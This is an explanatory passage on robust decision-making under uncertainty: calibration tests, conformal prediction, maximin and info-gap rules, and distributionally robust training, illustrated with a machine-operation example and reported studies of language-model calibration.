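A forecaster can also fail the test without the error changing which action is better. If the failure rate on Bold days were 0.03, the forecasts would be too low, but Bold would still beat Hedged by 75.7 to 72.8. The auditor mainly needs to know whether the true rate could lie beyond the switching point. If the true rate is 0.02, it takes about 275 Bold days for the switching point to be two standard errors from that rate. With 100 Bold days, even a correct forecaster has a 14 per cent chance of seeing four or more failures, when two are expected.

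A forecaster can pass the test without being well informed. The earlier forecaster who says 0.01 every morning and never recognises the dangerous days passes, because every day leads to Bold and the average forecast is right. Recognising the dangerous days would add 1.1 points a day, but a worst-case rule cannot identify them.

### When acting on the forecast is already the cautious choice

In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) asked how an agent should act if it knows only which tests a forecaster has passed. Each test uses a function h of the forecast f, and the forecaster passes if h(f) × (Y − f) averages zero, where Y is the outcome (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise). If h is always 1, the test checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. If h is 1 for forecasts that lead to Bold and 0 for the rest,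 the test checks this match on Bold days alone. A forecaster that passes one such test for each action is decision calibrated, and one that passes for every possible h is fully calibrated.

The agent then considers every pattern of true failure rates under which the forecaster would have passed. The robust rule is the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over this set of probabilities (maxmin expected utility). With no tests, this policy is the most conservative choice and ignores the forecasts. The set contains only the forecasts themselves under full calibration.

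The main theorem is that if the forecaster is decision calibrated, acting directly on the forecasts is minimax optimal, meaning that no other policy based on the forecasts can guarantee a higher expected payoff. The machine example, with its choice between Bold and Hedged, illustrates why. Each action's expected payoff is a straight-line function of the failure rate, so only the average rate matters on the Bold days, and the test fixes that average at 0.02. Only the average matters on the Hedged days too, and the test also fixes it. Acting on the forecasts therefore earns 78.8 points a day under every pattern in the set. In one of those patterns every forecast is exactly right, and no policy can earn more than 78.8 under that pattern.

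| Policy | Every forecast exactly right | Worst case, decision calibrated | Worst case, only the overall average right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the forecasts | 78.8 | 78.8 | 73.8 |
| Also choose Hedged at 0.03 | 77.7 | 72.6 | 67.6 |
| Always Bold | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Always Hedged | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

The seemingly mild precaution of choosing Hedged at 0.03 lowers the guaranteed payoff by about six points. In the worst case for this choice, the machine fails 4 per cent of the time on days with a forecast of 0.01 and never on days with a forecast of 0.03, so hedging on the 0.03 days gives no protection against the failures.

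If the forecaster has passed only weaker tests, the agent calculates a worst-case belief and takes the best action for it. For a forecast v, this belief is the probability p that minimises V(p) + s(v)p, where V(p) is the payoff of the best action at p and s(v) is a weighted sum of the test functions, with weights that keep the beliefs consistent with the tests. If only the overall average is right, the worst-case belief is 0.028 every day and the robust choice is always Bold. If the forecasts are right on average within each of several bins, the worst-case belief is the bin's average. The robust choice relies less on the detail of the forecasts, but it is not always the more timid action.

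Once a forecaster has passed the tests that make caution unnecessary, passing more tests never makes it necessary again, and several agents can use the same forecaster if it passes the tests for each of them. Suppose a maintenance crew sends an engineer whenever the failure probability exceeds 0.02. The crew needs to check the days with a forecast of 0.01 separately, because in the machine operator's test, errors on those days could cancel errors on days with a forecast of 0.03.

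The theorem assumes exact calibration and an agent that cares about average payoff. If the auditor can only bound the calibration error, choosing the threshold becomes a minimax regret problem. The researchers' experiments used forecasters whose errors did not correlate with their forecasts, which is a weaker condition than decision calibration. Training a network with a linear final layer to minimize squared error approximately produces this property. In one experiment the agent chose a staffing level for a bicycle-sharing service from forecasts of daily riders, and in the other it chose an investment level from forecasts of Californian house values. The payoff was 0.9 times the chosen level times the outcome, minus a cost that rose with the level.

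| Average utility | Bike sharing: direct | Bike sharing: robust | Housing: direct | Housing: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the direct rule | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Worst case for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

In ordinary conditions, the robust rule yields 2 per cent less utility than the direct rule for bike sharing and 4 per cent less for housing. In the direct rule's worst case, it yields 5 and 7 per cent more. If those were the only two possibilities, the robust rule would have higher expected utility when the worst case had a probability above about 37 per cent for bike sharing and 45 per cent for housing. Kiyani and colleagues constructed the worst cases mathematically, so the results do not show how often real changes resemble them. The housing experiment also gives the agent only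 two useful options, because with the costs they chose, the highest of the three investment levels is never the best.

### What calibration error misses

The most common summary of forecast quality is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. Because most forecasts never repeat exactly, auditors usually sort them into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency.

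Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, give an example in which a small calibration error makes every decision wrong. A forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50.01 per cent on half of all days, when it never rains, and at 49.99 per cent on the other half, when it always rains. Someone who takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not will be wrong every day. Yet each forecast is only 0.01 percentage points from 50 per cent, and forecasting 50 per cent every day would be perfectly calibrated. Smooth calibration error, which lets opposite errors at nearly equal forecasts cancel out, is therefore close to zero, while expected calibration error (ECE) without binning is about 50 per cent.

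Binning can hide the same problem. With ten equal bins, the two rain forecasts fall in separate bins, divided at 50 per cent, and the ECE is still about 50 per cent. With five bins, both fall in the bin from 40 to 60 per cent, and the ECE drops to zero. The machine's forecasts are all below 10 per cent, so the usual ten bins put them together and the test checks only the overall average. Suppose the machine fails on 3.5 per cent of Bold days and never on the others. The binned error is zero, but acting on the forecasts earns 73.8 points a day instead of the expected 78.8.

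If ECE is computed without binning, an agent that trusts the forecasts loses at most twice the ECE times the largest payoff range of any action. The argument is the same as for the 2e bound in the previous section. The umbrella forecaster reaches this limit. For the machine, an ECE of 0.005 allows a loss of up to 6 points a day, but the actual loss may be zero because ECE does not depend on where the switching point lies.

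Calibration decision loss is the most that any agent with bounded payoffs could gain by remapping the forecasts before acting on them. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that no finite sample is enough to estimate either this loss or expected calibration error (ECE) for arbitrary forecasters. If every forecast is different, each has only one outcome, so an auditor cannot tell a biased forecast from bad luck. The loss can be estimated if only monotone remappings are allowed, meaning those that never reverse the order of two forecasts, but allowing only gradual remappings is not enough. Decision calibration is also practical to test when there are few actions, because it needs only one average per action.

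Gopalan and colleagues also prove guarantees for two standard ways to correct forecasts. One sorts the forecasts into bins with equal numbers of cases and replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. The other, isotonic regression, finds the best correction to the forecasts without reversing their order. If the machine failed on 2.5 per cent of the days with a forecast of 0.01 and on 1.5 per cent of an equal number of days with a forecast of 0.03, isotonic regression would merge the two groups and assign both a probability of 0.02. In the rain example, it would change both forecasts to 50 per cent, so the umbrella carrier would be right half the time instead of never.

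Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to the forecasts, which blurs the difference between 49.99 and 50.01. If the forecasts are on average ε away from calibrated ones, suitable noise reduces ECE to the order of √ε, and they prove that no method that adjusts each forecast separately can do better in general. For the rain forecasts, √ε is 0.01. Noise of that size would be harmless when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it could erase the difference between failure probabilities of 0.03 and 0.04, which lead to different actions.

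### Prediction sets and certificates

A forecaster can give the agent, instead of a probability, a set of outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any model's output, using past cases with known outcomes to decide how large the sets must be. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it is unclear how this coverage guarantee relates to decision makers' goals.

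*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier paper by the four researchers behind the decision calibration theorem. It gives an answer for an agent that wants the highest payoff it can count on with probability 1 − α, which is the value at risk. If the agent knows only the prediction set, its minimax optimal choice is to apply maximin to the outcomes in the set. The paper also proves that a well-designed set keeps all the information such an agent needs.

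The set replaces the analyst's list of states. With the original machine probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a 90 per cent set contains only the normal state, so the rule picks Bold. A 95 per cent set adds the strained state, so the rule picks Hedged. A 99.5 per cent set must also include failure, so the rule picks Safe. With fewer than 199 past cases, the set must include every state to guarantee 99.5 per cent coverage, so the agent is using plain maximin again.

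Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays classified as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. An agent that maximised expected utility using decision-calibrated forecasts had the highest average utility, but it recommended no action for more than 60 per cent of the COVID-19 patients. The cautious rule, with α = 0.02, recommended no action for less than 10 per cent of them, and its average utility was less than 5 per cent lower.

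This result is compatible with the theorem about decision calibration because the two concern different goals. The payoff table gave 10 points for leaving a healthy patient alone, 4 for testing one, 0 for leaving a COVID-19 patient alone and 8 for testing one. If those are the only two possible conditions, leaving the patient alone has the higher expected payoff until the probability of COVID-19 passes 43 per cent. If a hospital finds that threshold unacceptable, its payoffs are wrong, and lowering the payoff for a missed case would fix this more directly than a cautious rule. A coverage guarantee also does not account for how bad the excluded outcomes are.

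Working in economics, Andrews and Chen (2025) independently reached a similar result in *Certified Decisions*. They study recommendations that come with a certificate, an upper limit on the loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. Any certified recommendation can be matched or improved by choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over some confidence set, because the parameter values for which the certificate would hold form a confidence set.

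Certificates are useful to an agent with a safe default. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the default has a loss of C. If the agent leaves the default only when the certified loss is no higher than C, its expected loss is at most C + α(1 − C). The excess over C arises only when the certificate fails, which happens with probability at most α. If the machine's default is Safe, Bold can do up to 540 points worse, so an agent that relies on 95 per cent certificates has an expected payoff at most 27 points below Safe's. With 99 per cent certificates, it is at most 5.4 points below.

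Andrews and Chen used certificates to choose a language model for users' queries, based on leaderboard data from August 2026. Among non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 had a higher estimated price-adjusted score than Mimo 2.5 but a much larger standard error. The methods that chose the model with the best certified score picked Mimo 2.5. They work much like a pessimistic learner, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.

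Their other application shows how much a certificate can depend on its assumptions. A programme in the Seattle area encouraged families to move to neighbourhoods with high estimated upward mobility. If families could end up in the worst of the recommended neighbourhoods, the data were enough to certify a benefit only when the families spread over at least 45 per cent of those neighbourhoods. In the experiment, they spread over about 35 per cent, and the certified gain was slightly negative.

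### How well calibrated current AI models are

Developers rarely publish the information needed for these tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also note that training a model to follow instructions and please human raters tends to worsen its calibration. Most benchmarks reward guessing, because admitting ignorance scores no better than a wrong answer.

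Independent tests have found large differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25 per cent scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so these results don't measure calibration alone.

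The size of the error depends on the difficulty of the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2025 or earlier, found an average confidence of 88 per cent and an accuracy of 79 per cent. The models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close. On average, they gave themselves a 34.2 per cent chance of being within one year, while the true probability, based on official life tables, was 9.6 per cent. A single correction for a mixture of tasks would therefore tend to leave the models overconfident on the hardest ones.

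Agents that carry out long tasks have shown larger gaps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 software tasks and then estimated the chance that each finished solution worked. The last column below gives the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure (AUROC), which would be 0.50 for random guessing.

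| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Kaddour and colleagues also compared added caution with correction. When they told GPT-5.2-Codex to search for bugs before giving an estimate, its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but its estimates dropped about equally for working and failing solutions. Fitting a curve from the original estimates to the actual results reduced the ECE to 0.01. The search lowered the other two models' estimates more on failing solutions than on working ones, which suggests it added some information, but neither difference was statistically significant.

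Even a nearly perfect correction may not make the estimates useful. Suppose automatically accepting a solution gains 1 point if it works and loses 1 if it fails, while human review scores 0. An agent that always estimates a 73 per cent chance of success accepts every solution. If only 35 per cent work, it loses an average of 0.30 points per solution. Correcting the estimates stops the loss, but the agent then sends every solution to review. To automate any of the work, it needs estimates that distinguish solutions that succeed from those that fail.

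Training can improve both properties. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, for accurately stating its chance of finishing a task. The main reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the agent does best on average by reporting the true probability. In a simulated household, the agent's ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss in its success rate. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent would be more reliable at deciding which tasks to hand over to a person than at deciding when to abandon an attempt.

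### When conditions change

Everything above depends on new cases resembling the cases in the test. The conformal guarantee requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Even then, it holds only on average. If one day in five is dangerous, a set with 95 per cent coverage could contain the true outcome on every ordinary day but on only 75 per cent of dangerous days. An adversary who can influence the forecasts or the stated confidence can also make new cases differ from past ones.

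Corrections for language models only partly carry over to new tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On science and trivia questions, the method had lower ECE than the strongest method that elicits only one estimate, but clear errors remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports an average error of 0.08 when its correction was used on new languages, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. Another version of the correction did well on familiar data but was worse than the raw probabilities when moved between sets of mathematics problems. For agents, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) report in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that their general-purpose correction had the lowest ECE on GAIA, a benchmark outside its training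 data.

An operator can keep testing after deployment, but detecting a forecast error takes time. If the machine's failure rate on Bold days doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, it takes about 200 Bold days for the expected number of failures to exceed the forecast by two standard deviations. Caution could limit the damage in the meantime. Switching to Hedged on those days loses 7.1 points a day if the forecasts are still right and gains 1.3 if the rate has doubled, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of a doubling is above 85 per cent. If the possible jump is to 0.10 instead, switching gains 26.5 points a day when the jump has happened, and a 21 per cent chance of it is enough to justify the switch.

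## Choosing the scenarios and probability sets for a maximin rule

An operator who cannot rely on corrected forecasts may turn to maximin or maxmin expected utility. Both rules require choosing which states to list, and maxmin expected utility also requires choosing the centre, width and shape of a probability set. Any of these choices can matter more than the forecast errors the rule is supposed to guard against.

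### Which states to list

Maximin picks Safe when all three machine states are on the list and Hedged when failure is left out. At the original estimates, Hedged has an expected utility of 76.4 and Safe has 40, so adding failure to the list lowers expected utility by 36.4 points a day. Safe is 140 points better on the one day in a hundred when the machine fails, but this advantage averages only 1.4 points a day. With the strained state still at 9 per cent, Safe has the higher expected utility only if the probability of failure is above 21 per cent, so an operator who lists failure is in effect treating it as at least that likely.

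Leaving failure out of the scenarios gives a better average here, but only by luck. Maximin then picks Hedged because of its payoff on strained days, and would still pick it if a failure destroyed the whole factory.

The choice also depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. Suppose the strained state consists of two equally likely conditions, a mild one in which Hedged earns 90 and a severe one in which it earns 30. The average is still 60, so expected utility doesn't change. But if the analyst lists the two conditions separately, Hedged's worst payoff drops from 60 to 30, and maximin picks Safe even if failure isn't on the list.

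Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, gives an example with sealed envelopes. One contains either $201 or $202. Another contains either $2 or one of five sums above $100,000. Maximin picks the first, but without the $2 possibility, it would pick the second. Sniedovich also quotes a 2002 book by Rustem and Howe, who warn that long lists of scenarios make the rule too pessimistic and recommend choosing "among genuinely likely values".

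The analyst should leave out states that are bad whatever the agent does. If the analyst adds a fire with a payoff of −600 under every action, all three worst payoffs become −600 and maximin can no longer rank the actions. For each remaining state, the analyst can calculate how probable it would have to be to justify the action maximin selects when the state is listed (21 per cent for failure), and ask whether anyone believes it is that probable.

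### Where to centre the set

A probability set usually consists of the distributions near an estimate. If the estimate is badly wrong, even a set that looks wide can exclude the true distribution. With 10,000 days of data from the faulty logger, for example, a set that extends six standard errors either side of the estimate still excludes the true failure rate.

A set can also include distributions far from the estimate but exclude a true distribution that is close to it. CVaR's set with α = 0.05 allows each estimated probability to grow up to twentyfold. Suppose a simulator puts the probability of failure at 0.0001 and that of the strained state at 0.09. The set then includes a distribution in which the machine is strained every day, at a total variation distance of 0.91 from the estimate. It excludes the true distribution, which is only 0.0099 away, because the probability of failure can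 rise only to 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002. If the estimated probability of failure is zero, as it often is with a short log, the set excludes every distribution in which the machine can fail.

Widening such a set adds implausible distributions long before it adds the true one. Correcting the centre is more efficient, for instance by giving every listed state a minimum probability. The mixed rule described earlier has a similar effect, because it allows for a probability of at least ε for any listed state.

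### How wide to make it

Suppose the set contains every failure probability within some distance of the estimate, with the probability of the strained state fixed at 0.09. The highest failure probability in the set is always the least favourable. Maxmin expected utility selects Bold if that probability is below 3.7 per cent, Hedged if it is between 3.7 and 21.2 per cent, and Safe if it is higher. The table shows which estimates lead to each action for sets of different widths.

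| Distance from estimate to upper end | Picks Bold for estimates up to | Picks Hedged for estimates up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 percentage point | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 3 points | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| 5 points | Never | 16.2% |
| 22 points | Never | Never |

With a distance of 5 points, the agent won't run the machine at Bold even after a perfect record. With 22 points, it picks Safe whatever the estimate is, so data can't change its choice.

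One way to avoid this is to set the width from the data. Suppose the upper end is a 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate, and the machine does not fail. The agent picks Safe for the first 12 days, Hedged once it has 13 days of data and Bold once it has 80. If there has been one failure, it needs 127 days of data to pick Bold. Because the agent checks the limit every day, its overall chance of moving to Bold too early is somewhat above 5 per cent. The limit allows only for sampling noise, so the operator has to add an allowance for bias. If the logger might miss half of all failures, the limit on the recorded rate has to be half as high, and the agent needs 161 days without a recorded failure to pick Bold.

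#### Why maximin can ignore data

Applying maximin to the agent's whole plan, including how it will respond to data, can produce a plan that never responds, as with Savage's ladder. For example, a plan might start at Safe and move to Hedged if the first 13 days are clean. If the true failure rate is 0.01, this plan averages 71.9 points a day after those 13 days, compared with 40 for staying at Safe. Its worst case is a failure rate of about 0.27, at which there is still a 1.7 per cent chance of 13 clean days and a mistaken move to Hedged. At that rate, the plan averages 39.83 points a day. Since Safe guarantees 40, maximin rejects the plan to avoid a possible average loss of 0.17 points a day.

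Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2024), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general version of this result. In their setting, a policy maker uses data to choose between the status quo and a new policy. No plan can outperform the status quo in states where the new policy is no better, so no plan can guarantee more than the status quo's worst result in those states. If the status quo does no worse in any other state, keeping it regardless of the data guarantees that worst result and is therefore maximin optimal, however large the study. Montiel Olea and colleagues trace the concern to Savage in 1951 and expect the same result whenever some state is "uniformly awful", like the fire.

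Restricting the possible failure rates does not solve the problem in the machine example. If the operator is sure that the rate is at most 20 per cent, the maximin plan is to run the machine at Hedged from the first day and never change. With a ceiling of 3 per cent, the plan is to run it at Bold instead. Each plan is the best response to the ceiling, and data cannot lower a ceiling that the operator fixed in advance. The policy maker cannot easily reject such plans as inadmissible either. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when even unlimited data could leave open which policy is better, every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some.

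#### Updating the set

The agent with the confidence limit does learn, because it takes the minimum after seeing the data. An agent with a single prior reaches the same decision whether it chooses a plan before seeing the data or an action afterwards. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a set of priors, and performance measured by regret, the two procedures generally lead to different decisions. In one of its examples, a policy maker has trial results from one population and has to treat another, where the effect may differ by up to k. The designer chooses the width k, and more data from the trial does not reduce it.

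Taking the minimum after updating on an observation can make an agent's predictions worse, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) shows with a prediction task. An agent has to predict whether Y is 0 or 1, knowing only that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. It first observes another variable, X, whose relationship to Y is completely unknown. Before the observation, the best plan is to predict 1 regardless of X, which is wrong a third of the time. After the observation, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, because X might determine Y entirely. This widening of the set of probabilities is called dilation. The minimax choice is then to flip a coin, which is wrong half the time. This happens whatever value X takes, so the agent knows in advance that the observation will make its predictions worse.

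An untested sensor can have the same effect on the machine's operator. Suppose the overall failure probability is known to be 0.01 and a new vibration sensor shows red on one day in ten, but nobody knows how its readings relate to failures. On a red day the failure probability could be anything from 0 to 0.10, so maxmin expected utility picks Hedged. On other days it is at most 0.011, so the rule picks Bold. This policy guarantees an average of only 86.2 points a day, because all the failures might happen on days without a red reading. Ignoring the sensor and always picking Bold guarantees 87.7. If every failure turned out to happen on a red day, hedging on those days would earn an average of 90.4, so it would be worth collecting data on the sensor before using its readings in the rule.

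Grünwald and Halpern give conditions under which each approach is minimax optimal. Ignoring an observation is optimal if, for every probability of the outcome that the set allows, the set includes a distribution with that probability in which the observation is irrelevant. Updating every distribution in the set is optimal if the set contains every combination of the beliefs that the agent could hold after different observations. The sensor example does not meet the second condition. A failure probability of 0.10 on red days and one of 0.011 on other days are each possible, but an agent that updates guards against both at once, even though together they imply an overall rate of 0.02, which the operator has ruled out.

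Grünwald and Halpern interpret the two procedures as games against a bookie who picks the least favourable distribution. The agent should keep to its original plan if the bookie has to choose before the observation, and update if the bookie can wait until afterwards. For an operator whose sensor is merely untested, the first game is usually the better model. Calibration is not enough to choose between the procedures, because they also prove that a calibrated way of updating a set can lead to decisions that are not minimax optimal.

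### Starting from a required payoff

Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is meant to remove the need to choose a width. The operator supplies a best guess and the lowest acceptable payoff. For each action, the analyst then finds how far a set around the guess can expand before the action might fall short of that payoff. This size is the action's robustness, and the operator picks the most robust action. The table shows the highest failure probability at which each action still has the required expected payoff, again with the strained state at 0.09.

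| Required payoff | Bold | Hedged | Safe | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.1% | 1.8% | Falls short | Bold |
| 60 | 5.6% | 10.1% | Falls short | Hedged |
| 40 | 9.0% | 21.2% | Any | Safe |

Ben-Haim (2010) argues that this is not worst-case analysis, because the sets usually grow without limit and so contain no worst case. He also gives a general argument that the method can disagree with maximin even when the operator knows the width. Suppose the failure probability could be as high as 6 per cent and the operator needs 75 points. Maxmin expected utility picks Hedged, which guarantees 67.4 points, over Bold, which guarantees 57.7. Both guarantees fall short of 75, but Bold earns 75 over a wider range of failure probabilities. Bold makes sense if a small shortfall is as bad as a large one, as it might be under a contract with a fixed penalty. If larger shortfalls are worse, Hedged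 may be the better choice.

According to Ben-Haim, under some conditions the more robust action is also the more likely to succeed, even when nobody has specified any probabilities. The machine meets these conditions when the requirement is 75, because Bold then succeeds at every failure probability at which Hedged succeeds.

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has two objections to info-gap. The first is that it is maximin under another name. Sniedovich proves this by constructing a maximin problem in which the agent chooses both an action and the size of a set. The payoff is the size of the set if the action meets the requirement throughout it, and zero otherwise. Ben-Haim accepts that maximin can always describe an info-gap choice if a suitable width for the set is picked afterwards, but replies that real decision makers cannot adjust their beliefs about the width to suit the answer.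 Both points seem correct, so this part of the dispute is largely about what counts as a new theory.

The second, more serious objection is that info-gap searches outwards from a best guess and stops at the first failure, although it is meant for severe uncertainty, in which that guess may be little better than a wild one. Sniedovich proves that the result does not depend on how far the possible values extend beyond that point. In his example, an investor divides money between two assets and requires a return of 10. If the best guess for the two returns is 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60 per cent in the first asset. As the guess moves from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the recommended share rises from zero to 100 per cent. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that the robustness measure is equivalent to an established one, the radius of stability, which describes only the neighbourhood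 of an estimate.

Ben-Haim acknowledges that a different best guess usually leads to a different decision. He defends the method on the grounds that it measures how wrong the guess could be before the decision fails, rather than assuming the guess is right. This is useful if the operator has some idea of how large the error might be, but otherwise a robustness of 9 percentage points doesn't indicate whether the action is safe.

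How much the guess matters depends on how many quantities are uncertain. In the machine example, only the failure probability varies, and a higher value is worse for both Bold and Hedged. Moving the guess therefore changes their robustness by the same amount and cannot change their order. The investor has two uncertain returns, and the guess determines which one is closer to a level that would cause a problem.

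Others have criticised how people apply the theory. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), a page on Sniedovich's website, quotes an assessment by Keith Hayes and three colleagues, who wanted users to explain why the method should give insight into their particular problem, not just claim that it handles severe uncertainty. Sniedovich (2022) was still repeating the same objections in a review, which dated them back to 2006.

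An auditor does best to treat info-gap's robustness as similar to the switching point. Robustness is the distance from the estimate to the point where an action stops being acceptable, while the switching point is where another action becomes better. Neither measures how likely the estimate is to be that far off.

### Why robust training overweights bad data

The shape of a probability set matters most in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), where the estimate is a whole training dataset. One common type of set contains reweighted versions of the data. For instance, training with conditional value at risk (CVaR) minimises a model's average loss (prediction error) on the fraction α of cases where its loss is highest.

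Designers use CVaR to protect minorities that they cannot identify, and they need to know only the size of the smallest group. If every group makes up at least a fifth of the population, setting α to 0.2 guarantees that no group's average loss is higher than the CVaR, because no group can have a higher average loss than the worst fifth of all cases.

But cases with wrong labels also tend to have high losses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training cases are mislabelled and the model fits the rest well. With α = 0.05, the model trains on the 50 cases with the highest losses, which will include all 20 mislabelled ones. Their share of the weight rises from 2 per cent to 40 per cent, which is again a factor of 1/α. Reducing the loss on these cases means learning the wrong answers, and anyone who can plant records in the data can exploit this.

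Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *DORO*, training a small neural network on 5,049 cases from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They compared ordinary training, which minimises average loss, with two forms of DRO, and measured accuracy overall and on the worst-off of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both forms of DRO did worse than ordinary training on both measures, even though DRO is meant to improve accuracy on the worst-off group. Their losses fell steadily during training, so the optimisation was working, but their accuracy jumped up and down.

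The researchers then removed the 200 cases that an ordinary model fitted worst, retrained the model from scratch and repeated the process until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 cases, DRO was accurate and stable. Finally, they flipped 20 per cent of the labels in this cleaned dataset. This only slightly affected ordinary training, but it made both forms of DRO unstable again and much less accurate.

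The flipped labels are the stronger evidence because the researchers knew they were wrong. The researchers removed 1,000 cases, a fifth of the data, only because a model fitted them badly. Some of those cases may have been correct records of unusual people, and removing hard cases makes any dataset easier to learn.

### Discarding the worst cases

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of cases with the highest losses at each training step and applies DRO to the rest. On the original COMPAS data, it was more accurate and more stable than plain DRO. Their theory requires ε to be at least the true share of bad data, which the user usually has to guess.

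Guessing too high a share of days to discard can remove the dangers the rule is meant to guard against. Suppose the machine's log covers 1,000 days, with 900 normal days, 90 strained days and 10 genuine failures. CVaR with α = 0.05 picks Safe. If the analyst discards the worst 0.5 per cent of days, this removes five failures and CVaR switches to Hedged, the same mistake that the faulty logger causes. If the analyst discards the worst 1 per cent, this removes all the failures and even maximin picks Hedged.

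Trimming therefore works best when the group or danger that needs protection is much more common than the bad data. Removing 1 per cent of cases will leave most of a group that makes up 20 per cent of the population. But if 2 per cent of the machine's records are wrong and it fails on 1 per cent of days, any ε large enough for the theory to apply could also delete every failure. The operator cannot tell from the loss alone whether a record is a mistake or a real failure. With only ten failures on record, the operator can check each one against the repair invoices, and should do so before discarding any.

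#### Wasserstein sets

Another type of set, based on the Wasserstein distance, allows cases to move as well as change weight. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. Distributions in such a set can give probability to a state that never appeared in the data, provided it is close to one that did.

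Outliers can still move the centre of the set far from the true distribution. Suppose a sensor's readings normally lie between 0 and 10, but on 1 per cent of days a glitch makes it record 1,000. The glitches alone move the recorded distribution a distance of about 10 from the true one, as far as shifting every reading by the full normal range would. A set designed to allow for small drifts in the readings would exclude the true distribution. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, note that in some simple regression problems, a small share of bad data can make the excess loss of standard Wasserstein DRO arbitrarily large.

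Their alternative measures the distance after leaving out the fraction ε of the data that contributes most to it. The set also excludes distributions that are too spread out, since without some such assumption the outliers could be genuine. If the data have d dimensions and a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the excess loss is at most proportional to ρ + √(dε), where ρ is the radius that allows for small movements. With 1 per cent bad data, √(dε) is 0.1 when d = 1 and 1 when d = 100. If the loss depends on only a small number k of combinations of the variables, the researchers prove a version of the bound with k in place of d. In their experiments on regression and classification with contaminated data, the method did better than standard Wasserstein DRO.

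Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that the method of Nietert and colleagues still mixes up bad training data, an error that exists before the agent chooses, with a change in conditions that comes afterwards. They show that as the radius ρ shrinks to zero, the method becomes a variant of CVaR, which concentrates on the cases with the highest losses.

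With ε = 0.01, DORO would discard the ten failures in the machine's log, raising Bold's average payoff from 87.7 to 93.6. A CVaR that keeps the worst 99 per cent of cases would instead discard ten normal days, lowering the average to 87.6. Discarding the failures corrects the estimate if they are logging errors, but if they are real, DORO omits a risk that CVaR would still count.

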